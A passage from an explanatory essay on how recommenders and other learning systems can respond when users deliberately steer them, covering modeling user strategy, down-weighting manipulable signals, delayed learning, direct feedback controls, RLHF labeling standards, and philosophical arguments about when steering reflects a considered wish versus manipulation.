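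Cen and colleagues doubt that platforms can model each user's goals well enough to predict how that person would behave under a different algorithm. Social media users differ greatly, have many ways to respond to a post, and act on information the platform doesn't have. Skalse and Abate's theorems about errors in models of human behavior support this doubt.

### When the learner expects teaching that isn't there

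A wrong model of a person's strategy can do more harm than assuming they have none. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this in cooperative settings, where the person and a robot want the same thing. A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

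In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking both answers are equally likely, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that there is a one-in-three chance the grass is allowed, but if it assumes the person is pedagogic, it concludes that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

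The effect of each assumption depends on the robot's payoffs. Suppose the robot gains 3 by crossing grass that is allowed, loses 1 by crossing grass that is forbidden, and gets 0 if it stays off. The table shows its average payoff.

| | Person is literal | Person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The literal robot always crosses the grass, since a one-in-three chance of gaining 3 outweighs a two-in-three chance of losing 1. The pedagogic robot does best when the person is teaching. When the person is literal, the pedagogic robot stays off allowed grass half the time because the person happened to take the pavement.

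Milli and Dragan prove that in any cooperative game, a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching it, does no better with a literal person than a literal robot does with a pedagogic person. They first show that a literal robot does at least as well with someone who teaches as with someone who doesn't, since teaching is meant to improve on ordinary behavior. They then show that with a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its assumption about the person is correct. The first step resembles the finding by Cen and colleagues that steering can't hurt a platform that has the same payoff as its user.

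The theorem compares two ways of being wrong, so it doesn't show that the literal robot is the better choice. In the grass example, assuming that people teach gains 0.5 when they do and loses 0.25 when they don't, so that assumption is better if more than a third of people teach.

The pedagogic robot did worse with real people than this suggests. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on data from the colored-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues, which compared people doing a task with people demonstrating it. Each robot had to pick the right one of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colors. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly.

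This was surprising because the pedagogic robot used a leading psychological model of teaching, fitted to people's demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the people with simulations that followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for almost 90% of the people who were just doing the task. In simulations where only 70% of the teachers followed the teaching model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

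A model in which people mix teaching with ordinary behavior matched the demonstrations much more closely, but using it did not make the pedagogic robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behavior better and still lead to worse conclusions about preferences.

Their example has nine responses to cat videos. People who dislike cat videos skip two and watch half of one. People who like them watch half of two and press "like" on four. One model of the people who like cat videos matches these proportions. The other wrongly predicts that they press "like" only a third of the time and otherwise watch half of the video. Both models correctly describe the people who dislike cat videos. If the learner assumes that the two groups are equally large, the accurate model gives a half-watched video a 50% chance of coming from someone who likes cat videos. The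 inaccurate model gives 67%, which is correct because two of the three half-watched videos came from such people.

The inaccurate model gives the right answer only because the learner is also wrong about the group sizes. People who like cats gave six of the nine responses, and a learner with the correct group sizes would get 67% from the accurate model. So correcting one error in a learner can make it less accurate if that error was offsetting another.

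### Giving less weight to signals that people can manipulate

A learner can avoid modeling each person's strategy by relying less on signals that people can easily change. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much less to rely on them in a simple case, where a decision-maker sees an action, x, and wants to respond to the characteristic behind it.

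For example, a shop might offer larger discounts to people who seem reluctant to pay. Let η be how sensitive a shopper is to price, and x how much they hesitate, for instance by leaving items in their cart. The shop sets a discount, y, in proportion to the hesitation it sees:

y = β × x

Shoppers want larger discounts, so they hesitate more when the shop gives hesitation more weight:

x = η + m × β × γ

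Here γ is how readily a particular shopper exaggerates, and m is how easy hesitation is to fake in general. All quantities are relative to the average shopper. The shop wants to minimize the average squared difference between y and η.

If every shopper exaggerated equally, the shop could subtract the exaggeration. But shoppers vary in how willing they are to exaggerate, so hesitation reflects a mix of that willingness and price sensitivity. Suppose the two vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and m is 1.

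A naive shop studies shoppers before it offers any discounts. Hesitation then equals price sensitivity, so the shop sets β, the weight it puts on hesitation, at 1. Once shoppers respond, half of the variation in hesitation is exaggeration, and the best weight for the new data is 0.5. If the shop switches to 0.5, shoppers exaggerate less, and the best weight rises to 0.8. If the shop keeps adjusting, it ends up at about 0.68, where the weight it uses is the best one for the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik call this weight a fixed point.

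| The shop's policy | Weight on hesitation (β) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore hesitation | 0 | 1.00 |
| Take hesitation at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adjust until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The best weight is below the fixed point of 0.68. At the fixed point, the shop is already making the best use of its data, so lowering the weight slightly barely reduces accuracy. The lower weight also reduces exaggeration, which improves the data, and this gain is much larger than the loss. Frankel and Kartik prove that the same holds across their linear model.

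The shop has to be able to stick to this policy. At a weight of 0.59 the data are cleaner, and a shop that reanalyzed them would find that they justify a weight of 0.74. Shoppers who expect the shop to switch to the higher weight will exaggerate more. Competition makes restraint harder, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose good borrowers to banks that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that the fixed point describes what happens in competitive markets, and that government could improve on it.

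Giving a signal less weight also doesn't make the results fair. Two shoppers whose price sensitivity is one unit above average can get very different discounts. At a weight of 0.59, one who exaggerates much more than most (γ = 1) gets a discount 0.94 above average, while one who exaggerates much less (γ = −1) gets a discount only 0.24 above average. The policy minimizes the average error, but honest shoppers still get smaller discounts because others exaggerate. The model also leaves out the time and effort shoppers waste on hesitating.

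A real learner usually sees several signals, some harder to fake than others. According to Frankel and Kartik, Ian Ball extended the model to this case in 2020, with people who differ in how readily they manipulate each signal. Ball asks how to combine the signals into one score when whoever receives the score will make full use of it. For example, a credit-scoring agency can commit to a formula even if the banks can't commit to anything. He also finds that under certain conditions, a decision-maker who can commit should respond less to every signal than at the fixed point.

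The consumer scores that Bonatti and Cisternas found best for firms similarly give recent purchases less weight so that consumers hold back less.

### Learning slowly

A learner can delay using the data instead of using less of it. People who value the future less than the present then gain less from misleading the learner. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a general method for repeated interactions in which the learner moves first and a person responds.

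Suppose a person can gain between 0 and 1 in each round and values each round at δ times the one before. If the learner ignores a response for D rounds, the most that the person can gain by misleading it is

ε = δ^D / (1 − δ)

This is the value of getting 1 instead of 0 in every round, starting when the response takes effect. Nobody would give up more than ε now to get it, so every response is within ε of the person's myopic best.

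The learner then needs a method that tolerates errors of this size. If ε is 0.1 and a buyer values a good at 0.63, the buyer will accept any price below 0.53 and refuse any price above 0.73. In between, the buyer may do either, so the seller can't locate the value exactly, but a single response can mislead it by at most 0.1.

The required delay depends heavily on how patient people are:

| Value of each round relative to the one before (δ) | Delay needed to keep ε at 0.1 |
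|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 rounds |
| 0.99 | about 690 rounds |
| 0.999 | about 9,200 rounds |

These figures are for the worst case, in which misleading the learner changes everything that follows. The incentive to mislead it is usually smaller in practice. For the cat-video viewer who discounted by 10%, a delay of two more videos was enough.

Delay also slows the learner down. The simplest method is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in turn, so that each one gets its feedback before its next move, but this can multiply the learner's losses by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by collecting responses in batches. In pricing, for example, the loss from dealing with patient buyers is then added to the ordinary loss from learning instead of multiplying it. For pricing and for one type of security problem, they also show how a learner that doesn't know δ can run several versions with increasingly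 long delays and combine what they find, though its losses are higher than if it knew δ.

The paper describes the delay as the work of a third party that holds back the person's responses from the learner. This is mainly a way to organize the mathematics, but people might trust a real intermediary to delay their responses more than they would trust a company's assurance that it isn't looking yet.

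The required delay grows without limit as δ approaches 1, which supports the objection by Cen and colleagues that delay won't stop people who think only about their eventual feed. The disagreement is therefore about how much users discount the future. Haghtalab and colleagues justify discounting partly by the chance that a person will leave. This fits someone trying out a new app better than someone who has used the same video app every day for years and expects to continue.

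Who is harmed by waiting also depends on the setting. Buyers lose nothing when a seller learns slowly, but a recommender's users get worse recommendations until it learns. A delay of 44 videos, meant to keep some people from steering, would lengthen the cold start for everyone. A new user who honestly skipped everything about football would see 44 more videos before any skip had an effect.

### Giving people a direct way to say what they want

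People who skip videos to change their feed are using a viewing decision to send a message. A learner can give them another way to send it, such as a button for "fewer like this," a setting that excludes a playlist from their taste profile, a private mode, or a box for written instructions.

The cat-video viewer gets 4 by watching the video and 5 by skipping it. Suppose the app adds a "fewer like this" button that costs her 0.1 in effort. She can now watch the video and press the button:

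1 − 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.9

This is better for her than skipping, and the learner gets accurate information about both of her preferences. Her watching shows that she enjoyed the video, and the button shows that she doesn't want many more like it.

But the button has to work often enough. If it has its promised effect with probability w, and otherwise the next ten videos are all about cats, she gets 3.9 + 2w. That is more than 5 only if w is above 0.55. If she believes the button fails half the time, she will go back to skipping videos she likes. A button that often fails can therefore leave the learner's data as distorted as before.

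Cen and colleagues give a more general argument for such controls. People steer only when the gain is greater than the effort, so a platform can reduce the gain as well as make steering harder, as designers often try to do. People gain little by pretending if honest behavior and a quick complaint already produce a good feed. Complaints also help the platform find users it has misunderstood, since it probably has no model that fits someone who keeps objecting to their recommendations. Cen and colleagues warn that controls should be easy to reach but should not appear so often that people treat them as a nuisance.

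A private mode or an excluded playlist lets people watch or listen to what they like without affecting their recommendations. The learner gets no information from that activity, which is still better than getting false information. Some of the TikTok users in the survey said they would watch different things in a private mode, so the app's record of their viewing is probably misleading about what they like.

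Written instructions can convey much more than a click. A user who writes "A cat video now and then, but no more than one in ten" sets a limit that no single click can express, and tells the learner directly what it had to guess from skips in the first example. The learner still has to interpret the words and reconcile them with behavior that may contradict them, as when someone asks for fewer cat videos and then watches every one.

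Whether people are honest when they tell a learner their preferences directly depends on whether their interests match the learner's. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model an assistance game in which the human tells the robot their preferences between possible actions before it acts. They show that the human has no reason to lie in the versions they study. In the paperclip game, by contrast, a person who liked both items almost equally had to give up a little value to show it.

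Their result depends on the assumption that the robot's only aim is to serve one person. If a shop asked its customers how much they could afford, people who would pay 10 would say 4. The colleague who wanted a more formal newsletter could tell the shared assistant to be extremely formal, which would be even easier than writing an extreme draft.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that a robot should track its uncertainty about what the human wants. They find that when the human sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that doesn't do this won't reliably leave decisions to the human. This suggests that a learner could use its model of strategy to decide when to ask people what they want. For example, a recommender that estimates a 30% chance that a user wanted a video they skipped can ask the user instead of acting on that guess.

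### Changing how people express their preferences

Even a direct question can produce misleading answers if people understand it differently from the learner. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studies whether researchers can get people to answer the way a learning algorithm expects.

In one study, people compared two short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. An algorithm that learns from these comparisons has to assume what people base them on. Most assume that people prefer the clip with the higher score, while others assume that people prefer the clip with the better decisions. The researchers measure the quality of decisions by regret, the score lost by not making the best move.

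People comparing two clips of a vehicle may choose differently depending on whether they judge its score or its decisions. Suppose the vehicle makes four moves and collects three coins in the first clip, for a score of −1, but ends up eight moves from the goal. In the second, it makes four moves toward the goal without finding any coins, for a score of −4, and ends up two moves away. If it then heads straight for the goal, it finishes with 41 points after the first clip and 44 after the second. People would pick the first clip if they judged by score and the second if they judged by decisions. A vote for the first clip would lead an algorithm that interprets votes as judgments about decisions to overestimate the value of coins.

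The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use the standard that the algorithm expects. Showing people the relevant numbers, such as each clip's score or regret, worked well, but this is only a test of the idea, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward. Training people to apply the standard also worked well for both standards. In a follow-up where people had to apply their training to a new task, however, the training no longer had any effect for one standard, perhaps because the task was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings.

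Participants in the study had nothing to gain by misleading the algorithm. But a learner that sees an unexpected answer could easily mistake a different reading of the question for steering, and wrongly correct for it. Wording also helped with freelancer ratings, which people did have a reason to inflate.

Explaining too much is risky. Training people to give the kind of answers an algorithm is designed for also teaches them something about how it learns, and in the music experiment, one sentence about how the algorithm learned was enough to change people's behavior.

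Some people's answers can mislead a learner because the question doesn't allow the true one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that labelers who have to choose the better of two language model responses sometimes can't compare them. One response might be more accurate and the other kinder. Someone forced to choose may pick differently on different days, which will look irrational to the learner.

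When a labeler keeps changing her choice between two answers, a learner that uses the noisy-choice formula would infer that she values them about equally, but she may be unable to compare them. If she valued them equally, correcting a typo in one should make her prefer it, whereas if she can't compare them, the correction may make no difference. A button for "I can't choose between these" would let her report this, and the learner wouldn't have to infer whether her changing answers came from carelessness, strategy or real uncertainty.

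### What each option requires

The options differ mainly in what the learner has to know about people, and in who bears the cost if it is wrong.

| Option | What the learner must know | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model the strategy | How many people steer, and what they think the learner infers | It draws confident conclusions from behavior that meant something else |
| Give manipulable signals less weight | How much people differ in their readiness to manipulate | It wastes good data or still rewards exaggeration |
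| Learn slowly | How much people value the future | Patient people still steer, or everyone waits too long |
| Offer a direct channel | Whether people's interests agree with its own | People ignore the channel or use it to mislead |
| Change how people answer | Which standard its own algorithm assumes | People tire, or learn how to steer |

Letting people tell a system directly what they want requires the least knowledge about each person, so it is the natural first choice for a recommender or personal assistant that is trying to help. It is of little use to a seller, because customers would use it to ask for lower prices. A seller can still give customers' behavior less weight or wait before using it, but both approaches depend on customers believing that the seller will keep its promises.

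Modeling the strategy is the only option that can help with data a learner has already collected. The others work by changing how people behave, so they have to be in place before people act. A company with ten years of clicks from users who may have been steering can't go back and offer them a button. It has to estimate how many were steering, and the cat-video example shows that the clicks alone may not be enough to tell.

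## When steering expresses a considered wish and when it is manipulation

Suppose a news app has correctly inferred that a reader skips celebrity gossip she would enjoy because she wants to steer the app toward more serious reporting. The app can show her less gossip, as she intends, or correct for the skips and show her the gossip she would otherwise have clicked on. A better estimate of her tastes won't settle which to do, because the app has already inferred that she enjoys gossip and wishes she read less of it.

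### The case for deferring to the steering

The argument for showing her less gossip is that steering is deliberate, it often reflects what a person wants to want, and undoing it restores the impulse the person tried to overrule.

Steering is often deliberate. Some listeners in the music experiment by Cen's group described careful plans. But people also steer without noticing, or out of habit after the learning has stopped, as participants in the ultimatum-game experiments seemed to do. A learner that follows a habit may be acting on a decision the person no longer stands by.

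The premise about wanting to want draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person* (1971), which distinguishes first-order desires to do something from second-order desires to have certain desires. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that the addict can say "a force other than his own" moves him to take it. Frankfurt contrasts this person with a "wanton," who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him to act. The reader who skips gossip resembles the unwilling addict, except that she has found a way to keep the temptation off her screen.

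But much steering involves no such conflict. The viewer who skips a cat video likes both cats and variety, and she doesn't want to lose either taste. A deliberate plan can also serve an impulse. Someone trying to quit gambling may, in a weak moment, search for betting videos so that the app will show him more.

The premise about restoring the impulse is easiest to examine in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item regardless. If time spent elsewhere is worth 1 per item, the averages for a session are

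items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and q is 0.8, so that the reader wants five items.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items read | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

If her skipping keeps p at 0.5 and an app that corrects for the skips raises p to 0.9, she reads more than twice as much and loses nearly all the benefit. At 0.95 she would be better off never opening the app, and in the model she quits. Until she quits, the app's records would show only rising engagement.

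But a system that discovers she enjoys gossip can record that preference and still leave gossip out.

### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested what happens when a system follows the preferences people wish they had. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from how likely people said they were to read each of the other 42 now or save it for later.

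In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered the same questions about the 42 posts, and each then got a recommendation for one of the ten remaining articles. One group got the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, another got the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than the random one on every measure.

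The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. For instance, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale, and all the differences are statistically significant.

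| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

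Everyone read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, so the ratings don't come only from people who liked the look of it.

People gave up only a little by their own ratings. In the training data, when the two models disagreed, the article picked for ideal preferences scored about 4 points lower out of 100 on how much people actually wanted to read it, and about 15 points higher on how much they ideally wanted to read it.

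The experiment supports the idea that people value a service that follows their wishes about their tastes, but it is weaker evidence that the service improves their lives. Each person read only one article, and people may give respectable answers when asked what they would "ideally" read or whether they feel better off afterward. The difference in willingness to return was also small. Nobody in the study was steering, so it can't show how often skipping an article expresses an ideal.

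### The case for correcting it

The most obvious reason to correct for steering is that it misrepresents the person's tastes. The reader's skips are misleading data for any purpose besides her own feed, such as estimating how many people enjoy gossip or deciding what to show similar readers. In the earlier example of chess fans who skip comedy, such distortions left both chess and football fans worse off.

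But behavior that misrepresents someone's preferences today may match them later. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people can change their values voluntarily, for example by practicing an art form so that they come to appreciate it. A listener who plays opera she doesn't yet enjoy may be doing this, and a system that went back to recommending pop would undo her effort.

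Users may also steer based on a mistaken belief about how the algorithm works. Some TikTok users in the survey by Haupt and colleagues would watch videos about beard-trimming to get more sports videos. If the app doesn't work that way, they will get more beard-trimming videos instead. The learner should then infer that they want sports, despite what they watched. Goodin (2010) argues in *Laundering preferences* that people often choose on incomplete information, so serving their real preferences can require setting aside what their choices seem to reveal.

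In both situations, the learner can correct its estimate of what a person likes and still act on what the person was trying to achieve. It can't do both when the aim comes at someone else's expense. Suppose two housemates share a thermostat that sets the temperature to the average of their requests. She is most comfortable at 23 degrees Celsius and he at 19. Honest requests give 21. If she asks for 27, the thermostat gives her 23, and he is four degrees too warm. She may have thought about this carefully and fully endorse it, so appealing to her considered wishes won't help him.

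### Whose wishes should count

Philosophers and economists have long debated which preferences a decision-maker should count. Goodin calls disregarding some of them "laundering" and looks for reasons to do it in people's own preferences. One reason is that a choice was misinformed. Another is that people might agree to drop their meddlesome wishes about one another if everybody else did the same. A person may also explicitly wish to be rid of a preference, as Frankfurt's addict does.

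Goodin also draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that the reason to satisfy other people's preferences is human sympathy. Sympathy can't require anyone to help sadists cause suffering, however many there are and however much they would enjoy it. On this view, a learner need not comply when someone steers a shared chatbot toward humiliating other users. Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, cautions that almost everyone has some suspect attitudes, such as envy, so a learner that discarded the wishes of anyone who had them would ignore nearly everybody.

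Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, also offers a test for rules that affect several people. He distinguishes people's personal preferences, which favor themselves and those close to them, from their moral preferences, which give everyone's interests equal weight. People can find their moral preference by asking which rule they would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone it affects.

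For the housemates, suppose discomfort grows with the square of the distance from a person's ideal temperature. If both make honest requests, each has a discomfort of 4. If she alone exaggerates, she has 0 and he has 16, an average of 8. If both exaggerate as much as a range of 15 to 30 degrees allows, the thermostat settles on 22.5 and the average is 6.25. Someone with an equal chance of being either housemate would prefer that both make honest requests.

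The thermostat's range shows why limiting outcomes is not enough. Goodin distinguishes output filters, which rule out certain results, from input filters, which exclude certain preferences. A cap of 30 degrees is an output filter that prevents the worst heat, but exaggerated requests still determine the temperature within the range, and the housemate whose ideal is nearer the middle wins. An input filter would treat her request for 27 as a request for 23.

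### Five cases

To tell a considered wish from manipulation, it helps to ask whom the act affects, whether the person would still endorse it if the learner correctly inferred their reason for it, and whether they could have expressed the same wish honestly.

| Act | Who bears the effect | Still endorsed if the learner understood? | Was there an honest channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping gossip to read less of it | Mostly the reader | Yes, since the app would show her less gossip | Sometimes, if a "fewer like this" button works |
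| Asking a shared thermostat for 27 degrees to get 23 | The housemate | No, since it would go back to 21 | Yes, she could have asked for 23 |
| Sending decoys to an advertiser | The advertiser, and people whose service depends on the data | Only if the advertiser then stopped profiling her | Rarely one that the advertiser honors |
| Rejecting low offers to teach an AI fairness | People who later bargain with the AI, and whoever runs it | Yes, if the developer wants a fair AI | Not in the experiments, which recorded only acceptances and rejections |
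| Uprating a niche book one dislikes | Mostly the niche readers, who gain | Yes, since the site could then recommend it to them directly | Usually not, since a rating covers only one's own taste |

The reader who skips gossip has the strongest claim to deference and the housemate the weakest. Uprating also has a strong claim, although it involves saying something plainly false. In the earlier book example, if the site removed the eight helpers' ratings because they don't like the niche book, it would stop recommending the book to the four people who do. By Harsanyi's test, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 104 readers would want the campaign, since it guarantees them a favorite book instead of a 96% chance of one.

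Each of the three questions has a weakness, and the decoys expose most of them.

### What counts as harming someone else

The principle that people may steer as they please when the effect falls only on them is hard to apply to a recommender, because each skip trains a model that serves other users. Goodin discusses a general form of this objection, James Fitzjames Stephen's argument against John Stuart Mill that every act affects somebody else. Mill's answer was that only certain interests count, those that law or common understanding treats as rights. Goodin replies that this is circular if people are granted rights over private matters because those matters affect nobody else.

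So the learner needs some view of what people are entitled to from one another. A housemate is entitled to an equal say over the temperature. An advertiser has a weaker claim to an accurate profile of a stranger, but a small business that pays for each click has a reasonable claim to real clicks. Decoy searches are therefore easier to defend than decoy clicks, though both hide a person's real interests.

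### Acts that work only if the learner is fooled

The reader would be pleased if the app learned her real preferences, because she could then stop skipping articles. The housemate would be disappointed, because her plan depends on the thermostat wrongly treating 27 as her real preference. This difference helps show whether someone is teaching a system or concealing something from it, but concealment can be justified.

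A person who hides a religious interest from a hostile government would also fail if the learner understood what he was doing, and so would a shopper who turns down a good price to keep the seller from learning what he would pay. If failing in this way were a complete test of manipulation, the test would favor whichever side holds the data, because the people with the most to fear from a learner have the most reason to mislead it. The test is therefore most useful when the learner serves the person or arbitrates between people with equal claims. Someone who sends decoys to an advertiser wants it not to profile her at all, and the advertiser could respect that wish by deleting the profile. Filtering out the decoys and keeping the rest would make the profile more accurate, which is the opposite of what she wants.

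### When the honest channel doesn't work

The housemate's exaggeration looks worse because she could have asked for 23. But having a direct way to state a preference proves little if it doesn't work. If the "fewer like this" button often failed, for instance, the cat-video viewer did better to keep skipping. People may also not know that a control exists, or using it may mean revealing something they want to hide.

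A company could also exploit this question by adding a button that does little and then treating everyone who steers in other ways as a manipulator. The learner should therefore count a person's failure to use the channel against them only if honest use of it would have had a reasonable chance of success. For the housemate, success means that her request counts as much as his, not that she gets 23 degrees, which no fair procedure guarantees. If an illness makes her feel the cold more, a request for 23 can't convey that, so the thermostat needs a way for her to explain.

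### Teaching an AI to be fairer than oneself

The people in Treiman and colleagues' experiments who rejected low offers in order to train an AI are harder to classify. They would usually have accepted some of those offers, so a learner designed to infer their real preferences might treat their stricter answers as insincere.

Goodin gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that people have several sets of preferences, none of which is the true one, and apply different sets in different settings. In public decisions they tend to suppress selfish preferences and express those suited to the role of a citizen. He cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted differently at village meetings than they had said they would, and that community values grew more important as the discussion went on. Telling people that their answers will train an AI that strangers will use may have a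 similar effect, and the preferences they then express could be what Harsanyi calls moral preferences, though this is a guess.

For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whether steering is manipulation would depend on the AI's job. They argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. They treat preferences as evidence about the standards, and criticize the common view that an AI should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of everyone. They point out that labelers who train language models already work this way, because they judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful rather than which they would enjoy.

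A developer building an AI to make fair offers should therefore welcome the stricter answers. A developer trying to predict which offers people accept should correct for them, because people who are trying to teach the AI may reject offers they would otherwise accept. Both are harder when only some of the people who agree to train the AI try to teach it, as in Treiman and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

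Wanting to teach a standard doesn't make the standard a good one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most labelers fail to notice some kind of discrimination, a system trained on their combined judgments will very likely do harm. In such cases, they suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most. The same concern applies when people train AI with the intention of teaching it morals.

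### A learner that decides which self is real

Deferring to considered wishes assumes that the learner can tell which wishes are considered. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle, a choice that doesn't follow from their model. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, explores a different view, which gives the parts of the brain that feel pleasure and pain more weight than the parts that override them, though he may in the end lean toward idealized preferences. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the articles people ideally wanted were less enjoyable, so someone who cares mainly about enjoyment could say that the recommender had made people worse off.

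Frankfurt's account doesn't remove the difficulty, because people can also have third- and higher-order desires, a problem raised in lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame. The reader might wish she liked gossip less and also wish she cared less about seeming serious. A learner that always follows the higher desire has to decide where to stop. There may also be no ranking for it to learn, since people sometimes can't compare an evening of fun with an evening of self-improvement.

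The risk grows when a learner acts on wishes that nobody has expressed. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests moving algorithms from what people want toward what they think they should do, for example by observing behavior over longer periods. It also suggests training algorithms on data from people who are happier or who make better decisions, such as safer drivers. Safer driving is fairly easy to define, but for a news feed, somebody at the company would have to decide whose reading habits are better.

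Goodin's own theory would similarly let officials act on a wish that a person denies having, if the person's other wishes imply it. His example, from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who understands the risks and still won't wear a seat belt, but whose life plans depend on staying healthy. A learning system with years of data could find such an implied wish behind almost any habit and use it to justify almost any feed.

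Steering gives the system better evidence of what a person wants, because she has already chosen which of her preferences to favor. An app that shows less gossip to a reader who keeps skipping it is acting on her choice, while an app that removes gossip from the feed of someone who reads it happily is guessing. Her choice may still come from an impulse or an old habit, so the app should make it easy for her to reverse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly describe a good assistant as one that helps people make hard choices with better information, without claiming to know which option is best. In their account, it also lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help someone harm others.

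This approach does little for people who want to steer but don't know how or lack the patience. Shirali's 2025 model suggests that these people end up serving the algorithm's objective. To help them, Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking users how long they wanted to spend and comparing the answer with how long they stayed. This would identify the reader in the earlier table who wanted five items and read fourteen. But the learner would still have to choose which version of a person to follow, because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, people's stated preferences about an experience can depend on when they are asked. A viewer may give one answer as the last video ends and another the next morning.
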